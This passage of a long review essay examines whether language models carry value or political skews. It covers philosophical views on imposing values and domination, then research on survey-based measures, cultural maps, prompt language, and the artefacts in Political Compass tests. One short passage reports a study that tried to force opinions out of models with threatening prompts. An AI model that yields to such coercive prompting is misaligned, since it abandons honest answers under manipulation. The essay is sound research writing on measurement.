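The company is still responsible. Young distinguished liability, which assigns blame for past actions, from the responsibility to change a process, which everyone who takes part in it shares. Those with more power over the process, or more to gain from it, should do more to change it, and an AI company has a lot of power and a lot to gain. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) draws a similarly broad conclusion about biased software, that there is a collective duty to remedy the social origins of the bias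 as well as to correct the programs.

The comparison with Sandy has limits. Young was concerned with people at risk of domination or serious deprivation, and a slightly one-sided paragraph on rent control puts nobody at risk of either. Her idea fits better where a model regularly misdescribes a group that wrote little of the training text and has few other ways to be heard. It also fits the training text, which many people produced, better than the release of the model, which is one company's decision.

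Republican theorists of freedom (unrelated to the US party) would focus less on an assistant's skew than on who controls it. Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner hold that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if that person leaves them alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a slave whose master never interferes is still a slave. On this account, even a perfectly balanced assistant could be a problem if the company could change its slant tomorrow without answering to anyone. This is plausible, since Google and xAI have both changed how their models, Gemini and Grok, handle contested subjects.

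Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that ordinary ideas of freedom already account for arbitrary power, because people subject to it are more likely to suffer interference. Pettit and Skinner reply that it matters whether others could interfere with impunity, however unlikely they are to do it. Competition and bad publicity may protect AI companies' users well enough if only the likelihood of interference matters. But if Pettit and Skinner are right, users would need firmer protection, such as rules that a company can't drop when it wants to.

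Republicans also disagree about whether domination needs an agent. In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit says it does, and that the agent must be a person or an organised group, not just a system or network. William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reads Marx as describing a wider kind of domination, in which a market that none of them controls dominates employers and workers alike. If Roberts's Marx is right, a skew that emerges from millions of texts might dominate users even though no one is their master. On Pettit's view, only the company or another agent can dominate them, and an unchosen skew is worrying mainly because it shows how much unsupervised control the company has. Pettit's version is easier to defend, because if a process with no agent can dominate people, it is hard to explain why Hayek's flood or Miller's wind can't.

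### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate:

- How reliably a developer can measure a model's defaults before release. If the results change with the wording of the test, ignorance is a better excuse.
- Whether a skew comes mostly from the pretraining corpus or from raters whom the company selected. The argument that models mirror society needs it to be the corpus.
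- Whether training a model to follow instructions removes the skews it inherited.
- How often users notice a default, and how completely they can change it by asking.
- Whether a developer can correct one skew without adding another. If it usually can't, it has a justification for leaving some of them alone.

People could agree on all of these and still disagree about the moral points:

- Whether imposing a value takes an intention, or whether carelessness or indifference is enough.
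- How much checking a company owes its users, and what gives it that duty.
- Whether a representative panel may settle the defaults for people who never agreed to its authority.
- Whether a process that nobody directs can impose anything on anyone.

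## Whose opinions the defaults resemble

A reader can see that a briefing on rent control puts displaced tenants first, but calling that a value skew also requires knowing which groups think that way. Researchers usually give a model questions from a survey that thousands of people have already answered, then measure how far the model's answers are from theirs.

### Scoring a model against a survey

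*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the best-known test of this kind. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. Pew records who its respondents are, so the researchers could work out the answers of each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons or people aged 65 and over.

A poll gives the share of people who chose each option. To get similar figures from a model, Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities it assigns to every possible first word of its answer. They recorded the probabilities of the letters that label the options (A, B, C and D) and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They compared refusals separately.

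To compare a model's percentages with a group's, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one set of percentages into the other. Moving an answer by two options counts as twice the work of moving it by one. For a question with N options, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the distance and N − 1 is the largest value it can take. A score of 1 means identical percentages, and a score of 0 means that the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale. The average over all questions is the model's representativeness for that group.

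An invented question shows the arithmetic. It asks how much legal limits on rent help tenants.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Model's score against this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | |
| Whole public | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Renters | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 |
| Landlords | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 0.57 |

The model puts 40 percentage points more on "a great deal" than the whole public does. To match the public, 10 of those points have to move one option along, 20 have to move two, and 10 have to move three. That is 80 points of movement, or a distance of 0.8, which gives a score of 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. The same steps give the other two scores. By these scores, the model's default on this question resembles the opinions of renters.

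The score depends on how varied the answers are as well as which way they lean. A model that always answered "a fair amount" would score 0.77 against the whole public, slightly better than the model in the table, even though 60% of the public chose a different answer.

### American and European groups

Santurkar and colleagues ran the test on nine commercial models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long out of date. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. On most topics, a model differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. This weakens the argument that models mirror society, because four of the nine were base models, which should mirror it most closely.

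The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. For example, the base model davinci scored 0.80 for similarity to people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 for people earning $100,000 or more. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, was closer to the higher earners, scoring 0.71 for them and 0.69 for the lower earners.

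In those figures, the later model was also further than davinci from both income groups and from liberals, the ideological group it resembled most. It scored 0.72 against liberals, while davinci had scored 0.77. Saying that text-davinci-003 had the opinions of American liberals would therefore be misleading. Real liberals disagree with one another, but the model usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. On contentious topics it came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates, a pattern that Santurkar and colleagues compare to a caricature.

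The comparison between base and tuned models is also rough, because the two companies published incomplete descriptions of their models and some of the supposed base models may have had instruction training too. AI21's feedback-tuned model resembled much the same groups as the base models, so human feedback does not always produce the change seen in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models, though generally liberal, gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion.

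The groups whose opinions every model matched poorly included people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group narrowed such gaps only modestly.

A newer study suggests that the pattern in education and income extends beyond America and beyond 2023. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models or versions of models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers agreed more with those of respondents who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as all 15 personal characteristics together,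 and the two combined explained considerably more. The models' answers may therefore be no closer to the views of a wealthy graduate in a country whose values they match poorly than to those of a poorer person elsewhere.

Overall scores in that study ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, on questions that all the models answered. Mistral, the only European developer in the test, had no clear advantage, since one of its models came second and another tied for last. But Wightman and colleagues scored each model by its distance from individual respondents, and a model can reduce that distance by giving moderate answers. Claude's high score may mean that it shares more of Europeans' values, or only that it seldom gives extreme answers.

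### Countries

Durmus, one of the researchers behind OpinionQA, also worked on a cross-country version at Anthropic, called GlobalOpinionQA. It contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of moral and political beliefs. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used it to test a single Anthropic assistant.

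Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which averages the model's percentages with the country's and calculates how much each differs from that average. Unlike OpinionQA's Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would get the lowest possible score, and so would one that always answered "not at all". OpinionQA's method would give them 0.67 and 0 on a four-option question, so scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

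The assistant's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but the assistant was often far more certain than any population. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among people, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy, so the assistant was closest to the Americans but still far from them.

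Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. For example, its answers to the Russian questions still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians.

### The values map

Researchers can also compare models with countries by placing them on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to summarise the World Values Survey. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the map uses ten indicators, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. Factor analysis reduces each person's answers to two scores, and a country's position is the average of its people's scores.

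One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values (security and conformity) to self-expression values (tolerance, autonomy and political participation). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that the United States is unusual on this map because it is strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies. A secular, self-expressive model may therefore be closer to northern Europeans than to the average American.

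In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that five of OpenAI's GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of cultural values. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) with three commercial models and nine small open ones from the United States, France, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Two open models could not be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. The other ten, including four from China, were all in its self-expressive half.

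The models' answers varied much more on religion and authority. Six of the ten models were on the secular side, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and one of the three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were on the traditional side. These positions are imprecise, since changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. The prompts also told the models to answer as a human being, often an "average" or "typical" one. Answers near Western Europe's may therefore reflect a mistaken estimate of the typical person's views rather than a tendency to give Western opinions when no persona is specified.

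The Economist ran a larger test of 25 models in June 2026. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's summary of the results, reports that most of them again sat in the self-expressive half. A model's position was hard to predict from its maker's country. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the axis between traditional and secular values. Grok stood apart from the rest on the traditional side. Tunguz attributes the similarity between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to shared training data and similar raters, and the distance between the two DeepSeek models to different post-training. Both explanations are plausible, but the models' positions alone can't confirm them.

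### The maker's country and the user's language

Other researchers have found that the country where a model is made matters a good deal when the subject is international politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models, some commercial and some open, to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably its writer seemed to view the person. This is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, because people ask chatbots questions such as who Edward Snowden is. But two models' scores could differ because of how they rate text as well as how they write it.

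English, French and Spanish prompts produced warmer descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian prompts produced descriptions more critical of the West. The location of the company that made the model also had a similar effect, and the gap was widest when both language and location differed. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and to Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

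Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty, as their makers' reputations might suggest. More surprisingly, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's favoured those associated with central planning.

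Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effects of language and country more carefully. They took 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from news coverage, and gave two American and two Chinese models the same 36,000 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Of these models, only GPT-4o-mini is closed and commercial. Another model judged whether each text supported or criticised the issue. The table combines the texts judged mostly or entirely critical.

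| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 10.5% | 8.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 17.8% | 16.3% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 19.2% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 19.0% | 30.4% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

On China-related issues, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave critical responses at about the same rate in English, and both did so much less often in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's rate in Chinese was closer to DeepSeek-V3's rate in Chinese than to its own rate in English. On US-related issues, switching to Chinese made only the Chinese models more critical. These rates don't directly measure hostility to a country, because the US-related issues included cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. Overall, Lim and Röttger found that the language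 of the prompt had a slightly larger effect than the country of the model's maker.

This fits with the earlier finding that Anthropic's model stayed closest to Western populations even when the questions were translated. Changing the language can move a model's answers somewhat towards those of the people who speak it, yet leave them closer to another population's. The questions also covered different subjects, since much of what people write in Chinese about Taiwan or Xi Jinping has no close English counterpart, whereas a question about trust or happiness reads much the same in any language.

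The language of the prompt also affects how models write about democracy. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial and open models in English and Mandarin. They used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire with 30 statements that people with authoritarian attitudes tend to endorse. They also asked 39 questions about each of the leaders of 197 countries. Most models scored on the non-authoritarian side of the F-scale and preferred democratic leaders, but both tendencies were weaker in Mandarin. On a six-point scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people most need "strict discipline" and a will to fight for family and country rose from 2.67 in English to 4.00 in Mandarin.

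Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then asked the models to name role models from 222 nationalities, and the models often named authoritarian figures in both languages. This test may be weaker evidence of a model's values than the other two, because a person asked to name a Libyan role model might reasonably choose someone whom many Libyans have admired.

### Where the findings agree

The most consistent finding is that models' answers favour self-expression. This was true of all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place and most of The Economist's 25, and the preference for democratic leaders is consistent with this. There is also fairly good evidence that recent commercial models' answers are closer to the opinions of educated and well-off people, at least in Europe. Secular values are common among the models but far from universal.

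Several of the tests also put models to the left of the American centre. OpenAI's tuned models resembled liberals in 2023, and the Washington Post's more recent test also found a left lean. But what counts as left depends on the country. Supporting publicly funded health care puts someone to the left of many Americans, but not of most Swedes. *Forskare* (Karlgren, 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology tested six models and that five landed in the middle of Swedish politics. This is probably the study of the 2026 election by Bruinsma and colleagues, which found that Grok was the outlier.

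A developer who wanted to remove a left lean would therefore have to decide whose political centre to aim for. If it chose the American centre, the model might be to the right of the Swedish one.

### Resemblance and cause

None of these tests can show why a model resembles one group more than another. Buyl and colleagues compared models by company and country. Although their title refers to the creators' ideology, they didn't measure the opinions of anyone who works at an AI company, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. Yet Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reported the study as evidence that models tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. A company's country affects which texts it collects, whom it hires as raters, which laws it must obey, and which customers it wants to please.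 Any of these could produce the pattern without employees putting their own views into the model.

In the OpinionQA results, the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described in its InstructGPT paper, many of whom were young and had degrees. Almost none of those raters were 65 or over, and the tuned models represented people of that age badly. The base models also represented older people badly, and if they really were base models, no raters had shaped them. The lack of older raters may therefore have made the problem worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Santurkar and colleagues also pointed out that the raters behind OpenAI's commercial models were not publicly known.

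The groups also overlap. In America, people with degrees are more likely than others to have high incomes, be liberal and not attend church. A model that acquired liberal opinions from any source would therefore probably resemble graduates too, even if no graduate had written or rated any of its training data. One of the 60 groups also has to be the closest match, even if that match is poor.

Training a model to follow a principle can also make its opinions resemble a particular group's. If models support same-sex marriage because they were trained to be fair, they match liberals on that question even though nobody set out to copy liberals.

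The dispute over imposition depends partly on whether a skew comes from the corpus, the raters or a principle, but any of the three could produce the same score on OpinionQA. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one of them and keep the others fixed. Durmus and colleagues partly did this when they compared versions of Anthropic's model with different amounts of RLHF. To their surprise, the amount had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is some evidence against the raters being the main cause, but it comes from only one model. That model's raters were mostly North Americans and its pretraining corpus was mostly in English, so both would have pushed its opinions towards those of the same countries.

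## Whether surveys and political tests measure anything stable

Looking for the cause of a value skew makes sense only if the skew exists. Much of the evidence that models resemble liberals, graduates or Americans comes from multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. It may favour whichever option comes first, or the prompt may not let it abstain. A sceptic can therefore accept every score in these studies and still suspect that the tests produced the opinions. If they did, it is hard to see how a company could be imposing those opinions on its users, who rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions.

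### The Political Compass Test

Much of this dispute concerns the Political Compass Test, a quiz written for people that has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex, including "the freer the market, the freer the people". Visitors respond to each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian, so a visitor who gets −5 on both is on the libertarian left.

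The site doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting weights to the resulting scores. In their reconstruction, 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social score for a social statement.

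To test a model, researchers put each statement in a prompt that lists the four options and asks for the model's opinion, usually with an instruction to pick exactly one. They read the choice from the model's reply or, as in OpinionQA, from the probabilities of the labels in front of the options. Then they score the 62 choices as they would a person's.

### Forced answers and reworded questions

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found twelve earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. They gave the test without forcing a choice to six open models and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of the OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The highest rate among all ten models was 76% of the statements, from an open Mistral model.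 In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

These models mostly had no default opinion on the statements, and the forced answers measured something else. Those answers may still matter, because some real users also force a choice, for example by asking for a one-word answer on whether to vote for a rent cap. But a researcher who reports only forced answers can't say how the model responds to users who don't force a choice.

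Forcing an answer also worked differently on different models. Röttger and colleagues tried four increasingly severe prompts, the last warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped once the prompts included threats.

They then kept the forcing and changed only the wording of the opening question, testing ten versions that meant roughly the same thing on the two models that had given the most valid answers. The table shows the largest resulting shifts.

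| Model | What the prompt asked for | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" on the statement | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | To "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each of these movements is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14.

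The answers changed again when the prompts asked for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. This looks more like a tendency to agree in one format, or to disagree in the other, than a set of opinions on about twenty separate subjects.

Further training can also change the scores, even when the training text isn't political. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. All eight versions of Mistral's model differed significantly from the original on both axes, and across the four models the political datasets had no more effect than the neutral ones. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't move left or right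 after reading mathematical formulae. If a model's score moves after training on them, the score probably reflects something besides politics.

### How a preference for "A" can pass for an opinion

Suppose researchers ask three models whether a city should limit rents. They first label "yes" as A and "no" as B, then swap the labels and ask again.

| | Chance of "yes" when "yes" is A | Chance of "yes" when "yes" is B | Average support | Average chance of picking A |
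|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 95% | 65% | 80% | 65% |

Researchers who asked only the first version would report that Models 1 and 2 favour rent limits equally. The swap shows that Model 1 chose the letter A three times in four, whatever A stood for, and has no lean on rents. Model 3 favours rent limits but also tends to choose A, so the first version exaggerates its support.

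In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured the preference for A as a model's average chance of picking A minus an unbiased model's chance, which is 1/k for a question with k options. Model 1 would score 25 percentage points and Model 2 would score zero. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 base and tuned models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4 and Llama 3. All the models had a substantial bias towards A, which was particularly strong in the smallest models and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

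They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The base models' answers became almost perfectly even, as if the models had picked at random. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still unlike Americans'. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The census questions are an odd test of opinion because they ask about things such as sex and health insurance. A model has neither, so spreading its answers evenly might be the most sensible response. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related problem in the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models appeared most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

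In the invented poll about how much rent limits help tenants, landlords spread their answers more evenly than renters. A model that picks at random, putting 25% on each of the four options, would score 0.90 for similarity to landlords and 0.78 for similarity to renters on OpinionQA's scale. The model would seem to share the landlords' opinions, but its higher score would reflect only their more even spread of answers.

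This casts doubt on some of OpinionQA's best-known results. The groups that its base models matched best, such as moderates and people on low incomes, spread their answers across the options more evenly than other groups in the same demographic categories. Older and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, spread theirs least evenly. The explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's tuned models, whose answers were far from even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the order and labels of the answer options could also explain these models' apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but they offer less evidence for that.

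People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions, and pollsters have long corrected for this. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) describes how to run the same checks on a model, such as reversing the options, removing the middle one or adding "don't know". According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the study found that models' biases are generally unlike people's. A questionnaire refined for people can therefore still mislead when given to a model.

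### Base models

Surveys seem to work worst on base models. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, report that Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) found base models impossible to survey on value-laden questions because the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt. This is consistent with both the near-random answers to the census questions and how heavily a base model's slant depends on the text it is given.

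There are other ways to study a base model. Lerner and Yvon asked no questions and measured how well models predict what politicians say. They used perplexity, which for a text of L words or word pieces is

2^(−log₂ P / L)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had 20 equally likely words to choose from. For speeches in the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of about 18 for the main centre-left and centre-right groups, and about 22 for members who belonged to no group. In party manifestos from ten languages, social democrats were usually the easiest to predict and nationalists the hardest. The tuned version of each model had trouble with the same parties as its base version.

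These results don't depend on option order or on the model's willingness to answer. But a model can predict a speech well without favouring its policies. The Greens' speeches were nearly as hard to predict as those of members without a group, so the pattern isn't a lean to the left, and it may partly reflect how much text each party has published. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) proposes having base models answer in their own words, which avoids the bias towards an option's position. It also cites an earlier finding that base models' answers are distributed more like people's than tuned models' are, so it may be too early to say that base models have no measurable opinions, although the evidence rules out using lettered options to measure such opinions.

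### Cultural tests

Questionnaires about national cultures have similar faults. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation among the answers of people in different countries. A study that used only one format could easily match a model to the wrong region's opinions.

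Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences changed when they had to give reasons first, and when the prompt cast them as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. These changes are weaker evidence of instability than those caused by reversing a scale, because a coach and a manager might reasonably like different letters, and giving reasons is supposed to affect a judgment.

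Khan and colleagues tested an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had four options, none of them neutral, but when it also had a fifth option for "no preference", it chose that every time. They conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. Training may instead have taught the model to take the neutral option whenever there is one, in which case the ranking would return in any task that required a decision. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that the ranking isn't what GPT-4o expresses by default.

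A short questionnaire is also a poor guide to a whole culture. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two cultural dimensions, the groups barely matched those they got from all six. This was true of both human and model answers, which is a reason to distrust short tests in general.

### What more careful tests find

A political test can be too imprecise to fix a model's exact position and still show its general direction. Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings, and all of them put both models on the libertarian left, even though the exact position moved a long way. Defenders of political testing argue that the direction is real and that better methods can recover it.

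One defence is that the scores are repeatable. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 commercial and open models three political questionnaires ten times each. Differences between the models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in scores, and nearly all the models scored in the libertarian left of the Compass. But the researchers used the same standard prompt every time, and a model that tends to pick option A will do so across all ten runs. The repeatability is therefore good evidence that the scores aren't random noise, but it doesn't show whether the question format biased them.

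To control for the effects of format, Debevc and colleagues gave the Compass to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels and other features for each model at each level of numerical precision. They also reversed the order of the options, the labels, or both, and averaged the results to cancel out any fixed bias toward a position or letter. Most models still leaned to the libertarian left, and the lean was clearer in the larger ones. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of answers to economic statements leaned left, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

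They also found that such a score is imprecise. Changing the language alone often moved it by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering made their results less scattered but moved them about a third of a point to the left, so the less scattered results were not simply a better estimate of the same position.

Agreement between different tests would also be evidence that they measure something stable. David Rozado found in 2024 that models lean left on a range of political tests, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies partly on that finding to justify using the Compass. But the tests don't agree on every label. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the Compass with SapplyValues, a questionnaire that scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. The models' social scores on the Compass had almost no correlation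 with their attitudes to authority (0.05) and a fairly strong one with progressivism (−0.64). These correlations are hard to estimate because nearly all the models sit in one corner of the Compass, but "culturally progressive" is probably a safer description of them than "libertarian".

The slant of a model's neutral writing can shift consistently with the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against a topic. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. The models tended to shift in the same way on the same topics, which random instability would not produce. A test in one language can therefore be misleading about other languages,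 even if it is accurate for the language it uses.

The hardest challenge for the defenders is that a model's lean on a questionnaire may not predict what it does elsewhere. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked 66 commercial and open models the questions from a Swiss voting-advice website. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no vote on each. Google's model refused almost every time. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points.

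The referendum test has artefacts of its own. Grok voted yes in only three of the 48 votes and opposed progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, so its votes are little evidence of whether it leans left or right. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48, but all the votes had already taken place, and the model may have learned some of the results from its training text. Even so, a model that leans left on general questions may not take the left's side on a particular law.

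Sakhawat and colleagues got a similar result when they had their 26 models label the political bias of about a thousand news articles. A model's economic score did not predict its errors on economic news, but the models' scores were so alike that the test had little chance of finding a link. Large tests with writing tasks are closer to ordinary use because they measure the slant of the text itself instead of inferring it from a questionnaire.

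### When a score near the centre means nothing

Random answers to the Compass average out to zero on both axes, so a score near zero doesn't establish neutrality. A single set of random answers can still score some way from zero. Under the weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, the economic score of a random answerer has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so one modestly left-wing result is weak evidence of a lean.

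A bad answering habit can also make a model look authoritarian. The first option is usually "strongly disagree", and a model that always picked it would score about 0 on the economic axis but a distinctly authoritarian +4.36 on the social one. The social score is skewed because agreement moves it in one direction on 12 statements and in the other direction on 31. If researchers vary the order of the options and average the results, the same habit gives a score of zero, which removes the false authoritarianism but could be mistaken for moderation.

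To tell these cases apart, Debevc and colleagues counted how many of the individual answers behind the score were strong ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") and how many pointed in the expected direction. These are the figures for the economic statements.

| | Strong answers | Answers pointing left |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 1B (the smallest model) | 79% | 50% |
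| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to answer as a centrist | 21% | 64% |

The smallest model scored near the centre, although most of its answers were strong ones. It apparently wasn't responding to the content of the statements, because the figure stayed at 50% even when it was told to answer as a supporter of the libertarian left, the authoritarian right or any other corner. That also makes it unlikely that the model had firm views that happened to split evenly. When told to be a centrist, the largest model chose much milder answers, but most of them still pointed left.

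Barmettler's analysis scored any reply that didn't fit an option, such as a refusal, as the midpoint of the scale. The main result held when Barmettler tried other values, but in a study with many refusals, this scoring could make a model that mostly declined to answer look balanced. Zero on the Compass also isn't the middle of any actual electorate, because the statements have hardly changed since 2001 and the political centre differs between countries.

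US agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, but a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model is neutral. The model could have been guessing, or it could have learned to recognise political questionnaires and decline them. An agency would need to see the individual answers, and preferably some of the model's ordinary writing, before treating the score as evidence of neutrality.

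### What a developer could find out

The best-supported claim is the broad one that many tuned models lean to the cultural and economic left on questionnaires, and that the lean persists when researchers vary the wording and shuffle the options. The evidence is strongest for the larger open models, which Debevc and colleagues tested most thoroughly. For commercial models, the direction of the lean is better documented than its stability across formats.

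Surveys and political tests can't place a model precisely. Changing the language or wording of the questions can shift a model's results by as much as half a point on the Political Compass, or by a small distance on a cultural map, so differences of that size between two models may not be meaningful. Before claiming that a model resembles a particular group, researchers need to check that the group's answers aren't simply more evenly spread than everyone else's. Multiple-choice surveys also can't reliably measure a base model's opinions. This undermines the most obvious way to find out how post-training changes a model's values, which is to give the model the same survey before and after.

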